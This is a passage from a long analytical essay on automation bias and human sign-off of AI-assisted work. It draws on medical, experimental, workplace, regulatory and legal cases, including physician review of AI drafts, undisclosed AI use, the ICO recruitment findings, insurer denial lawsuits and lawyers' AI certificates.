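In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. These answers don't show how well the physicians thought they had checked the drafts. Someone might call the drafts safe because they assume a doctor will correct the bad ones. The published survey results don't include the physicians' estimates of how many errors they had caught, so the simulation measured their performance but not the accuracy of any claim they might make about their review. It also had no comparison group writing replies from scratch,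 and such a group might have made some of the same mistakes.

Reviewers do much better in some conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. A garbled word is often easy to see, and a clinician who took part in the consultation knows what the note should contain. The same review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. That could help explain why so many physicians missed the errors involving the blood clot and the ketoacidosis.

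Doctors can also leave AI drafts unused. According to audit logs analysed in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world pilots, and clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. The simulation may therefore overstate how many errors would reach patients. But neither finding measures how many errors clinicians catch in the drafts they do use, and careful checking takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), based on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, warns that correcting a draft may take longer than writing the reply.

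### Expertise and seeing the AI's answer first

Some of the best-known earlier evidence of automation bias comes from radiology. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested scores that supposedly came from an AI. Both the least and the most experienced readers were right roughly 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and 45% for the most experienced.

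A newer study of skin disease found more resistance among doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) described the experiments in a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, and Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence level, while others also saw an explanation, such as one written by a large language model.

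With the written explanation, laypeople's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the answer alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy still improved because the AI was right five times out of six. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could therefore conclude that they were checking the AI well.

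In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming the disease in each of 12 cases. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since a physician can compare an explanation with what they already know. That may be part of the reason, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would score the same.

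The physicians also rejected a lot of correct advice. The AI was right in almost 80% of cases, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time. This looks more like a general reluctance to follow the AI than skill at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half made their own diagnosis first. The others saw the AI's answer at the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. The researchers called participants deferential if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Among laypeople, it was about 8 points higher on average, a difference that could have been due to chance.

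Lead author Orson Xu told Columbia DBMI, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that this effect was visible even among physicians. The effect supports having reviewers form their own view first, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Final accuracy did not differ reliably between the two orders in either group. The label "deferential" is also rough, because the AI was wrong in only two or three cases per physician. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of such cases right would get two out of two wrong with a probability of 0.885² ≈ 0.78, and would count as deferential. This applies to both orders, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it exaggerates how many physicians deferred.

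The same problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students, who did the physicians' task and were more often deferential. Some of them may have known fewer of the diagnoses.

Other evidence suggests that experts with their own view can resist bad advice. The intensive care physicians in Festor and colleagues' simulation, who rejected most of the dangerous recommendations, had also chosen a dose before seeing the AI's. The researchers did not test showing the recommendation first, so the rejections may be due to the physicians' training, the order, or how obviously dangerous the doses were.

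Participants in the skin study rated their confidence in each diagnosis, whereas the message simulation included no self-report. Without AI, physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (correlation 0.08). With written explanations the correlation was 0.49, even though the explanations improved accuracy less than the AI's answer alone did. For laypeople, a written explanation of a wrong answer made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. A physician's confidence after reading the AI's explanation may therefore help indicate whether the diagnosis is right, but a patient's may not. The ratings don't measure how sure people were that they had checked the AI properly.

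### Estimating one's own score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people how well they had done with AI. In the first of two experiments, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per question, but chose the final answer themselves. On average, they thought they had answered 16.5 correctly, but the actual average was 13.0.

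ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so the participants introduced slightly more errors than they removed. They thought ChatGPT would have got 17.7 right without them, so much of their overconfidence may have been misplaced confidence in the AI. In response to an open question about how they had used it, 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

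Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 82 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. When one correct and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the person was more confident in the correct one about 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Lower confidence was therefore some indication of an error, but not enough to identify which answers needed rechecking.

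In the second experiment, which is essential for interpreting the first, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without AI.

| Group | Estimated correct answers | Actual correct answers | Estimated errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 10.3 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four questions, so by that measure AI did not make people more overconfident. The bonus did not correct the overestimation. The comparison changes a little if we count errors, which is what matters to someone relying on a review. People without AI expected about 62% as many errors as they made, and people with ChatGPT expected only 43% as many. AI reduced the number of errors, but it reduced people's estimates of their errors by a larger proportion.

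This is the most direct evidence here that people misjudge the quality of work they have done with AI. It does not directly test sign-offs, because participants estimated how many answers were right, not how many of ChatGPT's mistakes they had noticed. They were also members of the public doing unfamiliar puzzles. People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly were slightly worse at estimating their scores (correlations of about 0.2 in both experiments), so familiarity with the technology does not seem to solve the problem.

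### How often people follow wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people followed an AI's wrong answers and how confident they felt. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

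In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Those with chatbot access consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

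People followed the chatbot's wrong answer in 79.8% of consultations, but it misled them less often than that, because many would have reached the same answer on their own. Participants without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. When the chatbot had the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 31.5%. That loss of 14.3 points is an average across all the puzzles, but participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If it made no difference to the rest, the loss per consultation was 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So out of 100 consultations with a wrong answer, people followed it in about 80, but around 53 of those 80 would probably have been wrong anyway.

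Shaw and Nave also did not observe how closely people checked the answers. Some participants may have considered the chatbot's answer, found that it matched their own first thought, and accepted it. They would have checked poorly, but they could still truthfully say that they had considered the answer.

People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Their accuracy averaged about 51% across both kinds of puzzle, only about five points higher than for people working alone. Confidence was not reliably lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In a later experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, a ten-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being correct. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness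 to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid for accuracy.

Shaw and Nave ran two further experiments to see what would change people's behaviour. In one, they gave half the participants 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, they paid half the participants 20 cents per correct answer, with a chance of winning more, and told them immediately whether each answer was right.

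| Condition | Correct AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit made people less accurate but did not make them follow wrong answers more often. Lack of time is unlikely to be the only reason people review poorly, at least on short puzzles like these.

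Payment and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%, and people also followed slightly more of the correct ones. This is good evidence that reviewers can become more selective. The same people received both, so we can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. They also did better on a puzzle without the chatbot (64.2% correct, compared with 42.4%), so part of the gain probably came from thinking harder about the puzzles in general.

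Their accuracy still depended heavily on whether the AI was right. People were more accurate when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, by 38 percentage points without payment and feedback and by 36 points with them. The feedback was also unusually good, because participants learned the correct result within moments of every answer. A doctor who sends a faulty message may never find out, unless the employer routinely plants errors as an audit and tells the doctor which ones got through.

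## Surveys and disclosures set against measured AI use

In most of these experiments, participants had little to lose by answering honestly. At work or school, a person who admits to using AI may lose a client's trust, a good grade or a publication. Someone who makes a false statement about their AI use may therefore have forgotten or never noticed what the AI did, or may know and prefer not to say.

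### Signed records before AI

Doctors were signing inaccurate notes before AI began drafting them. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl et al., 2019) compared the notes nine trainee emergency physicians wrote for 180 patient encounters with audio recordings and observers' records of those encounters.

The physicians' notes listed questions about a median of 14 body systems, such as the heart or the digestive system, but researchers could confirm a median of only 5 from the recordings. For physical examinations, the notes listed a median of 8 systems, and observers confirmed a median of 5.5. Overall, the researchers could confirm 38.5% of the systems that physicians documented asking about and 53.2% of those they documented examining.

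Some of the unconfirmed entries may have been true. A physician can learn a patient's history from an earlier note, and an observer can miss a quick glance at someone's skin. But many of the entries probably resulted from templates that automatically fill in normal findings and billing rules that rewarded longer lists at the time. The comparison cannot distinguish physicians who overlooked a template's text from those who knowingly left it in.

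The study included only nine trainees, so its exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. It is still a useful baseline, because finding that half the examinations recorded in AI-drafted notes never took place would not by itself show that AI made the notes worse. An AI scribe that writes down only what it hears might even make them more accurate.

### Disclosures in scientific papers

Scientific papers allow a comparison on a much larger scale, because many journals ask authors to disclose AI use and researchers can estimate that use from the text. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required disclosure in January 2025. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. The methods or acknowledgements disclosed the use of AI for writing in only 76 of them, about 0.1%.

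He and Bu estimated actual AI use by comparing the adjectives in abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing, then calculating which mix of the two best fitted each group of abstracts. This method estimates AI use across a group but doesn't identify individual papers. In the first quarter of 2025, 0.43% of papers disclosed AI use. The estimated number that used it was about 40 times higher, which implies roughly 17% of papers.

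The 0.1% figure makes authors look worse than they were, since many papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT came out. The 2025 figure is more relevant but is based on fewer than 20 disclosures, because the sample included only 4,513 papers from that year. He and Bu would also have missed disclosures that authors made in a cover letter or submission form. Their method cannot distinguish a paper that AI wrote from one where it only polished the English, which some authors may not think they need to disclose.

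The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used a commercial AI-text detector that flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%) submitted to its ten journals in 2024, according to Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. AACR requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit, but fewer than 25% did so, according to a Nature report quoted in Price's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025).

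The 25% figure is ambiguous. If fewer than 25% of authors with flagged abstracts disclosed AI use, more than 2,000 flagged manuscripts came without a disclosure. If fewer than 25% of all authors disclosed it, the number of disclosures could be close to the number of flagged abstracts, and there might be no gap in the totals. Even then, the authors who disclosed might not be the ones whose abstracts the detector flagged.

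The behavior of AACR's peer reviewers hints that unwillingness to disclose AI use plays a part. After AACR banned them from using AI in late 2023, the detector flagged fewer reviews for a while before the number began rising again. Reviewers who responded to the ban must have known they were using AI.

Disclosure is far more common at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use. They also found statements in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference where authors could disclose in a checklist or the main text. Computer scientists may use AI more and feel less embarrassed about it, but a dedicated place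 to disclose it probably also helps, as the menu did in the postcard experiments.

Mohapatra and Pruthi did not estimate how many of the other authors had used AI. They found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that did not share authors, saying that a language model was used to polish the writing but not for the ideas, methods or analysis. The statement could be true of all 95 papers, but authors who copied it may not have thought about whether it fit their own work. A detector classified the statement as AI-generated.

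### How false positives change the gap

A detector that flags human writing by mistake makes authors seem less honest than they are. Let q be the share of papers flagged, p the share that really contain AI text, and f the false positive rate, meaning the share of human-written papers that the detector flags. If the detector catches all AI text, then

q = p + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f) ÷ (1 − f).

Evanko and Di Natale measured the false positive rate, f, by running the detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT was released. It flagged 40 (0.22%). The study by He and Bu gives no false positive rate, though they acknowledge that their method could mistake formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers for AI writing. The table applies the same range of rates to both studies.

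| False positive rate | AACR abstracts wrongly flagged | AACR abstracts with AI text | Papers using AI per disclosure (He and Bu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (measured by AACR) | about 20 | 22.8% | 40 |
| 5% | about 485 | 18.9% | 30 |
| 10% | about 1,020 | 14.4% | 19 |
| 15% | about 1,625 | 9.4% | 6 |

False positives hardly matter at the rate AACR measured. The rate may be higher now, because people who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, but it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

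He and Bu's ratio is more sensitive to false positives, and a false positive rate of about 17% would eliminate the gap. But a constant error rate cannot explain why their estimate rose so much after 2022, so a large gap probably exists even if 40 to 1 is too high. Detectors also miss some AI text, especially when people have edited it, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

False positives matter more when someone accuses an individual author. At a false positive rate of 5%, about 18% of the flagged AACR abstracts would contain no AI text, so hundreds of authors who truthfully disclosed nothing would appear to have hidden AI use.

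### Hidden use at work and the penalty for disclosure

The best-known figures on hidden AI use in ordinary jobs come from a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to Melbourne Business School, it covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, 58% of whom said they intentionally used AI at work. In the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 57% of employees said they hid their AI use and presented AI-generated work as their own.

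Presenting AI text as one's own is different from hiding AI use, since people can do the first, as some of the postcard writers did, without feeling that they are hiding anything. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* describes the 57% more loosely, as people who were not transparent about AI or avoided revealing it.

Answers also varied widely between countries. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 43% of respondents in New Zealand and 87% in China said they had presented AI-generated content as their own. Chinese workers may hide their AI use more often, use AI more often or feel freer to admit it, and the survey had no record of their actual use to compare with their answers.

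People have a good reason not to disclose their AI use. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments that participants had less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, investors' trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%.

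Trust also fell when people added that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, found that people who disclosed AI use seemed less authentic and less committed to their work, and that their way of working seemed less normal.

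Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use, so whether staying silent preserves more trust depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and 40% if a third party exposed them (the 40% is invented for this example). If the chance of exposure is below one half, the designer loses less trust on average by saying nothing.

The risk is often much lower than that. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied participants in paid online research. The researchers running the studies approved 99.6% of the submissions where participants had used ChatGPT for help. In 60 of the submissions they had ruled on, the participant's chat showed that the instructions banned AI, and the researchers paid for all 60.

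A disclosure rule without checks therefore mostly penalizes the people who obey it. The penalty could shrink as AI use becomes normal, and some employers may already reward AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that workers might exaggerate their AI use if their employer wants them to use it, and the economist Alex Imas agreed that the context matters. An employee eager to look up to date could then sign a source claim that gives the AI too much credit.

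### Developers' estimates of time saved

People can also be wrong about AI when they have no obvious reason to mislead anyone. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), as METR (2026) restated.

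The developers were making something like an influence claim, since they had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. If a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 71 with it, a developer who thinks AI saved 20% would guess that the task would have taken about 89 minutes without it. The developer may know exactly how long the work took and still overestimate the time without AI by about half an hour.

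METR did not find the slowdown again in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 developers from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks the true savings were larger, because between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. A developer who says today that AI saves time is therefore probably right. The 2025 result still shows that experienced developers were wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work, even after weeks of working both with and without it. Such statements have also become harder to check, because some developers now run several AI agents at once and do other work while they wait, so METR no longer considers their recorded times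 reliable.

### Telling forgetting from hiding

Researchers can estimate how much people hide by making it safer to admit something. In a list experiment, participants see several statements and report only how many are true of them, without saying which. Half the participants, chosen at random, get a list that also includes the sensitive statement. If their average count is 0.14 higher, about 14% of people are admitting to it, but nobody can tell who they are.

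In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto ran a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates. Almost three times as many admitted to cheating with AI in the experiment as when asked directly. Students who falsely denied cheating remembered what they had done but were unwilling to admit it.

Other research with students also points to shame. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI, but respondents estimated that about 90% of their peers did. When the researchers asked other students to explain the difference, those students mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago. But students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, as KQED points out. Computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026)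 described closing tabs or dimming their screens when others were near, which is hard to explain as forgetting.

Sehgal and colleagues found less evidence that people hide their AI use. They asked 504 people on Prolific directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study on the site, and 11.3% said yes. Among 1,996 people in a list experiment, which hides individual answers, the estimate was 14.2%. The difference could easily be due to chance. The question did not mention breaking any rules, which may be why people were not much more open when their answers were hidden.

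Yet actual use seems to be much more common than either figure suggests. Sehgal and colleagues also obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them with the times of their studies. Of these workers, 68.4% had used it for help with a study at least once. About 63% of the surveyed group also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If they behaved like the 408, at least 0.63 × 68.4% ≈ 43% of everyone surveyed should have said yes, about three times the share estimated by the list experiment.

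Forgetting could explain much of that difference. The 408 workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and they used ChatGPT for only 1% of them. Without the heaviest 5% of users, the share was 0.4%, or about seven submissions per worker over up to three years. Few people would remember all of those, and some might remember none.

But 43% may be too high. The 408 workers were experienced participants who had agreed to share their records, and Sehgal and colleagues counted any ChatGPT output that could have helped answer a question, whether or not the worker used it. They used an AI model to do the counting, and one mistake in years of records was enough to mark someone as a user. Some workers may also have remembered asking ChatGPT about a study but not thought of it as help.

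People also seem to underestimate how readily they turn to AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when given the task. This was an error of prediction rather than memory, but someone who thinks of AI as a tool for harder work may answer a survey from that belief and leave out dozens of small uses.

A log can show that a "no" was false, but not whether the person forgot the AI's part or hid it. The empty author field on the postcards had the same ambiguity. Anonymity reduces hiding but not forgetting. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 57% of employees said they hid their AI use, but that figure leaves out anyone who had forgotten it or was still hiding it.

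## What courts and regulators found behind signed statements

Regulators and courts sometimes compare what people said about the human role in a decision with documents and testimony about what happened. The people in these cases were doing their own jobs, and somebody else was relying on what they said. The records are less complete than a researcher's logs, but they show how people explain themselves after someone has found a mistake, which most of the experiments do not.

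### Employers who believed a person was deciding

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about software that assesses job applicants. In its report of 31 March 2026, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions as part of the process. But according to the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers saw their tools as decision support, mainly because they believed that a person was meaningfully involved.

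They based this belief on their procedures. The tools scored each candidate's "fit" from, for example, a written application or a skills test, using weights the recruiter had set for traits such as adaptability. Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand.

The procedures did not reliably produce a review. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers with many applications from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

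In the ICO's main case study, a manager can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. Its *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* says the same of a manager who interviews the highest-ranked candidates and rejects the rest by hand without considering every application. A recruiter who weighs up every candidate's score, answers and other material, such as a CV, before each decision is meaningfully involved.

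The statement "A manager reviews our applications" can therefore be true for the people who got an interview and false for those who didn't, even though the same manager clicked a button for both. The manager may sincerely believe it, since the applications they read closely are the ones they will remember. The statement is least likely to be true for the rejected candidates, to whom the safeguards matter most.

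Employers buy these tools partly because reading every application takes so long. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Spending three minutes on each would take a manager 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. If such a company says a person considered every application, it should be able to show which staff had enough time to do so.

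Because many employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, they had not put the required safeguards in place, and their privacy notices did not properly inform candidates about the automation. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. The ICO wrote to the employers it thought were likely to be making automated decisions, with specific recommendations and a date for acting on them. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) says it wrote to 16 organisations and all have committed to act, but its *Next steps* says 16 employers have "already confirmed" that they will act, so it may have written to more.

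The findings come from voluntary conversations, not an audit or investigation. The ICO did not name the employers, give a number for "most", or look at what happened to individual candidates. The report also does not describe timing managers or testing whether they could spot a bad score. It is good evidence that employers can mistake a procedure for a review, but it does not show how often a manager's claim to have considered a candidate was false.

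### Doctors who signed denials in batches

Two American lawsuits concern a similar promise to patients. Cigna, a large health insurer, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether a patient's diagnosis justified a treatment. Cigna's plan said a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, would decide whether care was medically necessary.

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, citing corporate documents and former Cigna officials, reported that PxDx let these doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

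Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors did not review these claims individually. Cigna defends PxDx as a simple process for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments. It says that PxDx applies only after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra when a claim is denied, and that the process does not use AI or an algorithm. If that is right, a doctor wouldn't need to open a file to see that a diagnosis did not match the treatment. But then whoever set the rules made the important decisions, well before any doctor signed a denial. The ICO considered a similar situation under UK law and concluded that helping to design a scoring tool does not count as involvement in the decisions it later produces.

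Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it met the plan's requirement because its doctors controlled PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument on 31 March 2025, reasoning that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He let part of the case continue because the patients had adequately alleged a breach, but he did not determine how the doctors had worked.

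The same ruling shows how hard it is for patients to find out who or what decided their insurance claims. Three of the original plaintiffs could not pursue their legal claims about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated in an affidavit that their insurance claims had not gone through it. They suggested that this evidence was speculative but had no evidence to counter it, since only Cigna had the records.

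By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, after a third left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to seek permission to represent a larger class of patients (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

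### UnitedHealth's care algorithm

The other lawsuit, against UnitedHealth, is about nH Predict, a program that projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The company's plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions on claims. The plaintiffs, former patients or their heirs, allege that the program made those decisions instead. UnitedHealth calls this a "faulty premise", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The company has also said the tool is only a guide.

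The evidence reported so far about UnitedHealth concerns pressure on staff and the overall pattern of denials. Unlike Cigna, it has not faced reports of doctors signing within a second or two. The health news site STAT reported that, according to internal documents, managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected, as recounted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so an employee held to that goal could examine every patient carefully and still have almost no freedom to disagree with the algorithm.

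The Minnesota court also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the company behind it. Staff deferring to the program could explain the increase, but so could a stricter policy introduced at the same time.

In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents because comparing the company's practices before and after it adopted nH Predict may show who was making the decisions. They include its policies since 2017, performance evaluations of the staff who recommend care, material from its internal AI review board, and documents on whether it designed the program to replace physicians' decisions. The company does not have to disclose the program's source code or data. UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had been involved in decisions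 to issue notices ending coverage, so there could be thousands of individual accounts of those decisions.

No court has decided whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the parties were still arguing in August 2026 over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

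### The Minab school strike

People can also say that a human makes the decisions while knowing little about a particular decision. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Both statements can be true, because he could know the general practice without knowing what happened in this strike. Responsibility for the strike is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that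 attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

### Lawyers' certificates and signatures

The federal court for the Western District of North Carolina requires a certificate about AI with each brief. In one case there, a lawyer signed the certificate and then filed a brief containing false material. He later wrote that he had certified "that [he] did not use AI to write the brief, which was true", but had failed to verify sources he received from other lawyers who were not officially on the case. The judge replied, "That is not, however, what he certified," according to a legal blog post republished by Spill. The court's standing order requires that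 an attorney, or a paralegal working for one, has checked every statement and citation for accuracy.

The lawyer seems to have remembered the certificate as covering only the source of the text, but it also covered review. He may have been right that he had not used AI himself. But a person who receives material from colleagues may not know how they produced it, so a truthful "I did not use AI" offers little protection against invented sources. He was also required to check every citation, and doing so would have protected the court.

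In *Smith v. Polk* (August 2026), from the same district, a lawyer whose filings contained fabricated quotations had not filed the certificate, which she said was an oversight. She told the court that she did not use AI for legal research, and that although she had AI "embedded in her practice", the program could not hallucinate (invent false material). She said that she "must be the origin" of the quotations, which sounds more like a conclusion she reached by ruling out the program than a memory. The judge noted that she had neither named the program nor supported her claim about it, and that how the quotations got into the filings "remains a mystery" (Berman, 2026, *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*).

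Her confidence in the program may have been misplaced. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. The program in *Smith v. Polk* may work differently, and newer systems may do better. But if a lawyer rules out AI as the source because she believes it can't make such mistakes, her account of where the text came from is only as reliable as that belief.

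She had run her briefs through LexisNexis software and fixed any error that looked "alarming", but the court's order required a person to do the checking. The judge still dropped the proceedings with a warning, because she had accepted responsibility.

Three days earlier, a federal court in Connecticut had dealt with a similar gap in *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn Newtown*. A lawyer explained that he had written his brief himself, then used three AI tools to improve it. Worried about hallucinations, he used Lexis to check that every case existed and that he had cited it correctly. He did not adequately check the page references or the quotations, some of which were false. He could still have sincerely said that he had verified his citations.

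The court held that a lawyer's signature "certifies human diligence, not mechanical output", and that Rule 11 requires lawyers at least to read the cases they cite. It fined the lawyer in the case $3,500 and referred him to a disciplinary committee, although his candour counted in his favour. In April, an Oregon appeals court had ruled that having AI write a brief and then only checking its citations bears no resemblance to competent practice. These decisions clarify what review lawyers claim to have done when they sign.

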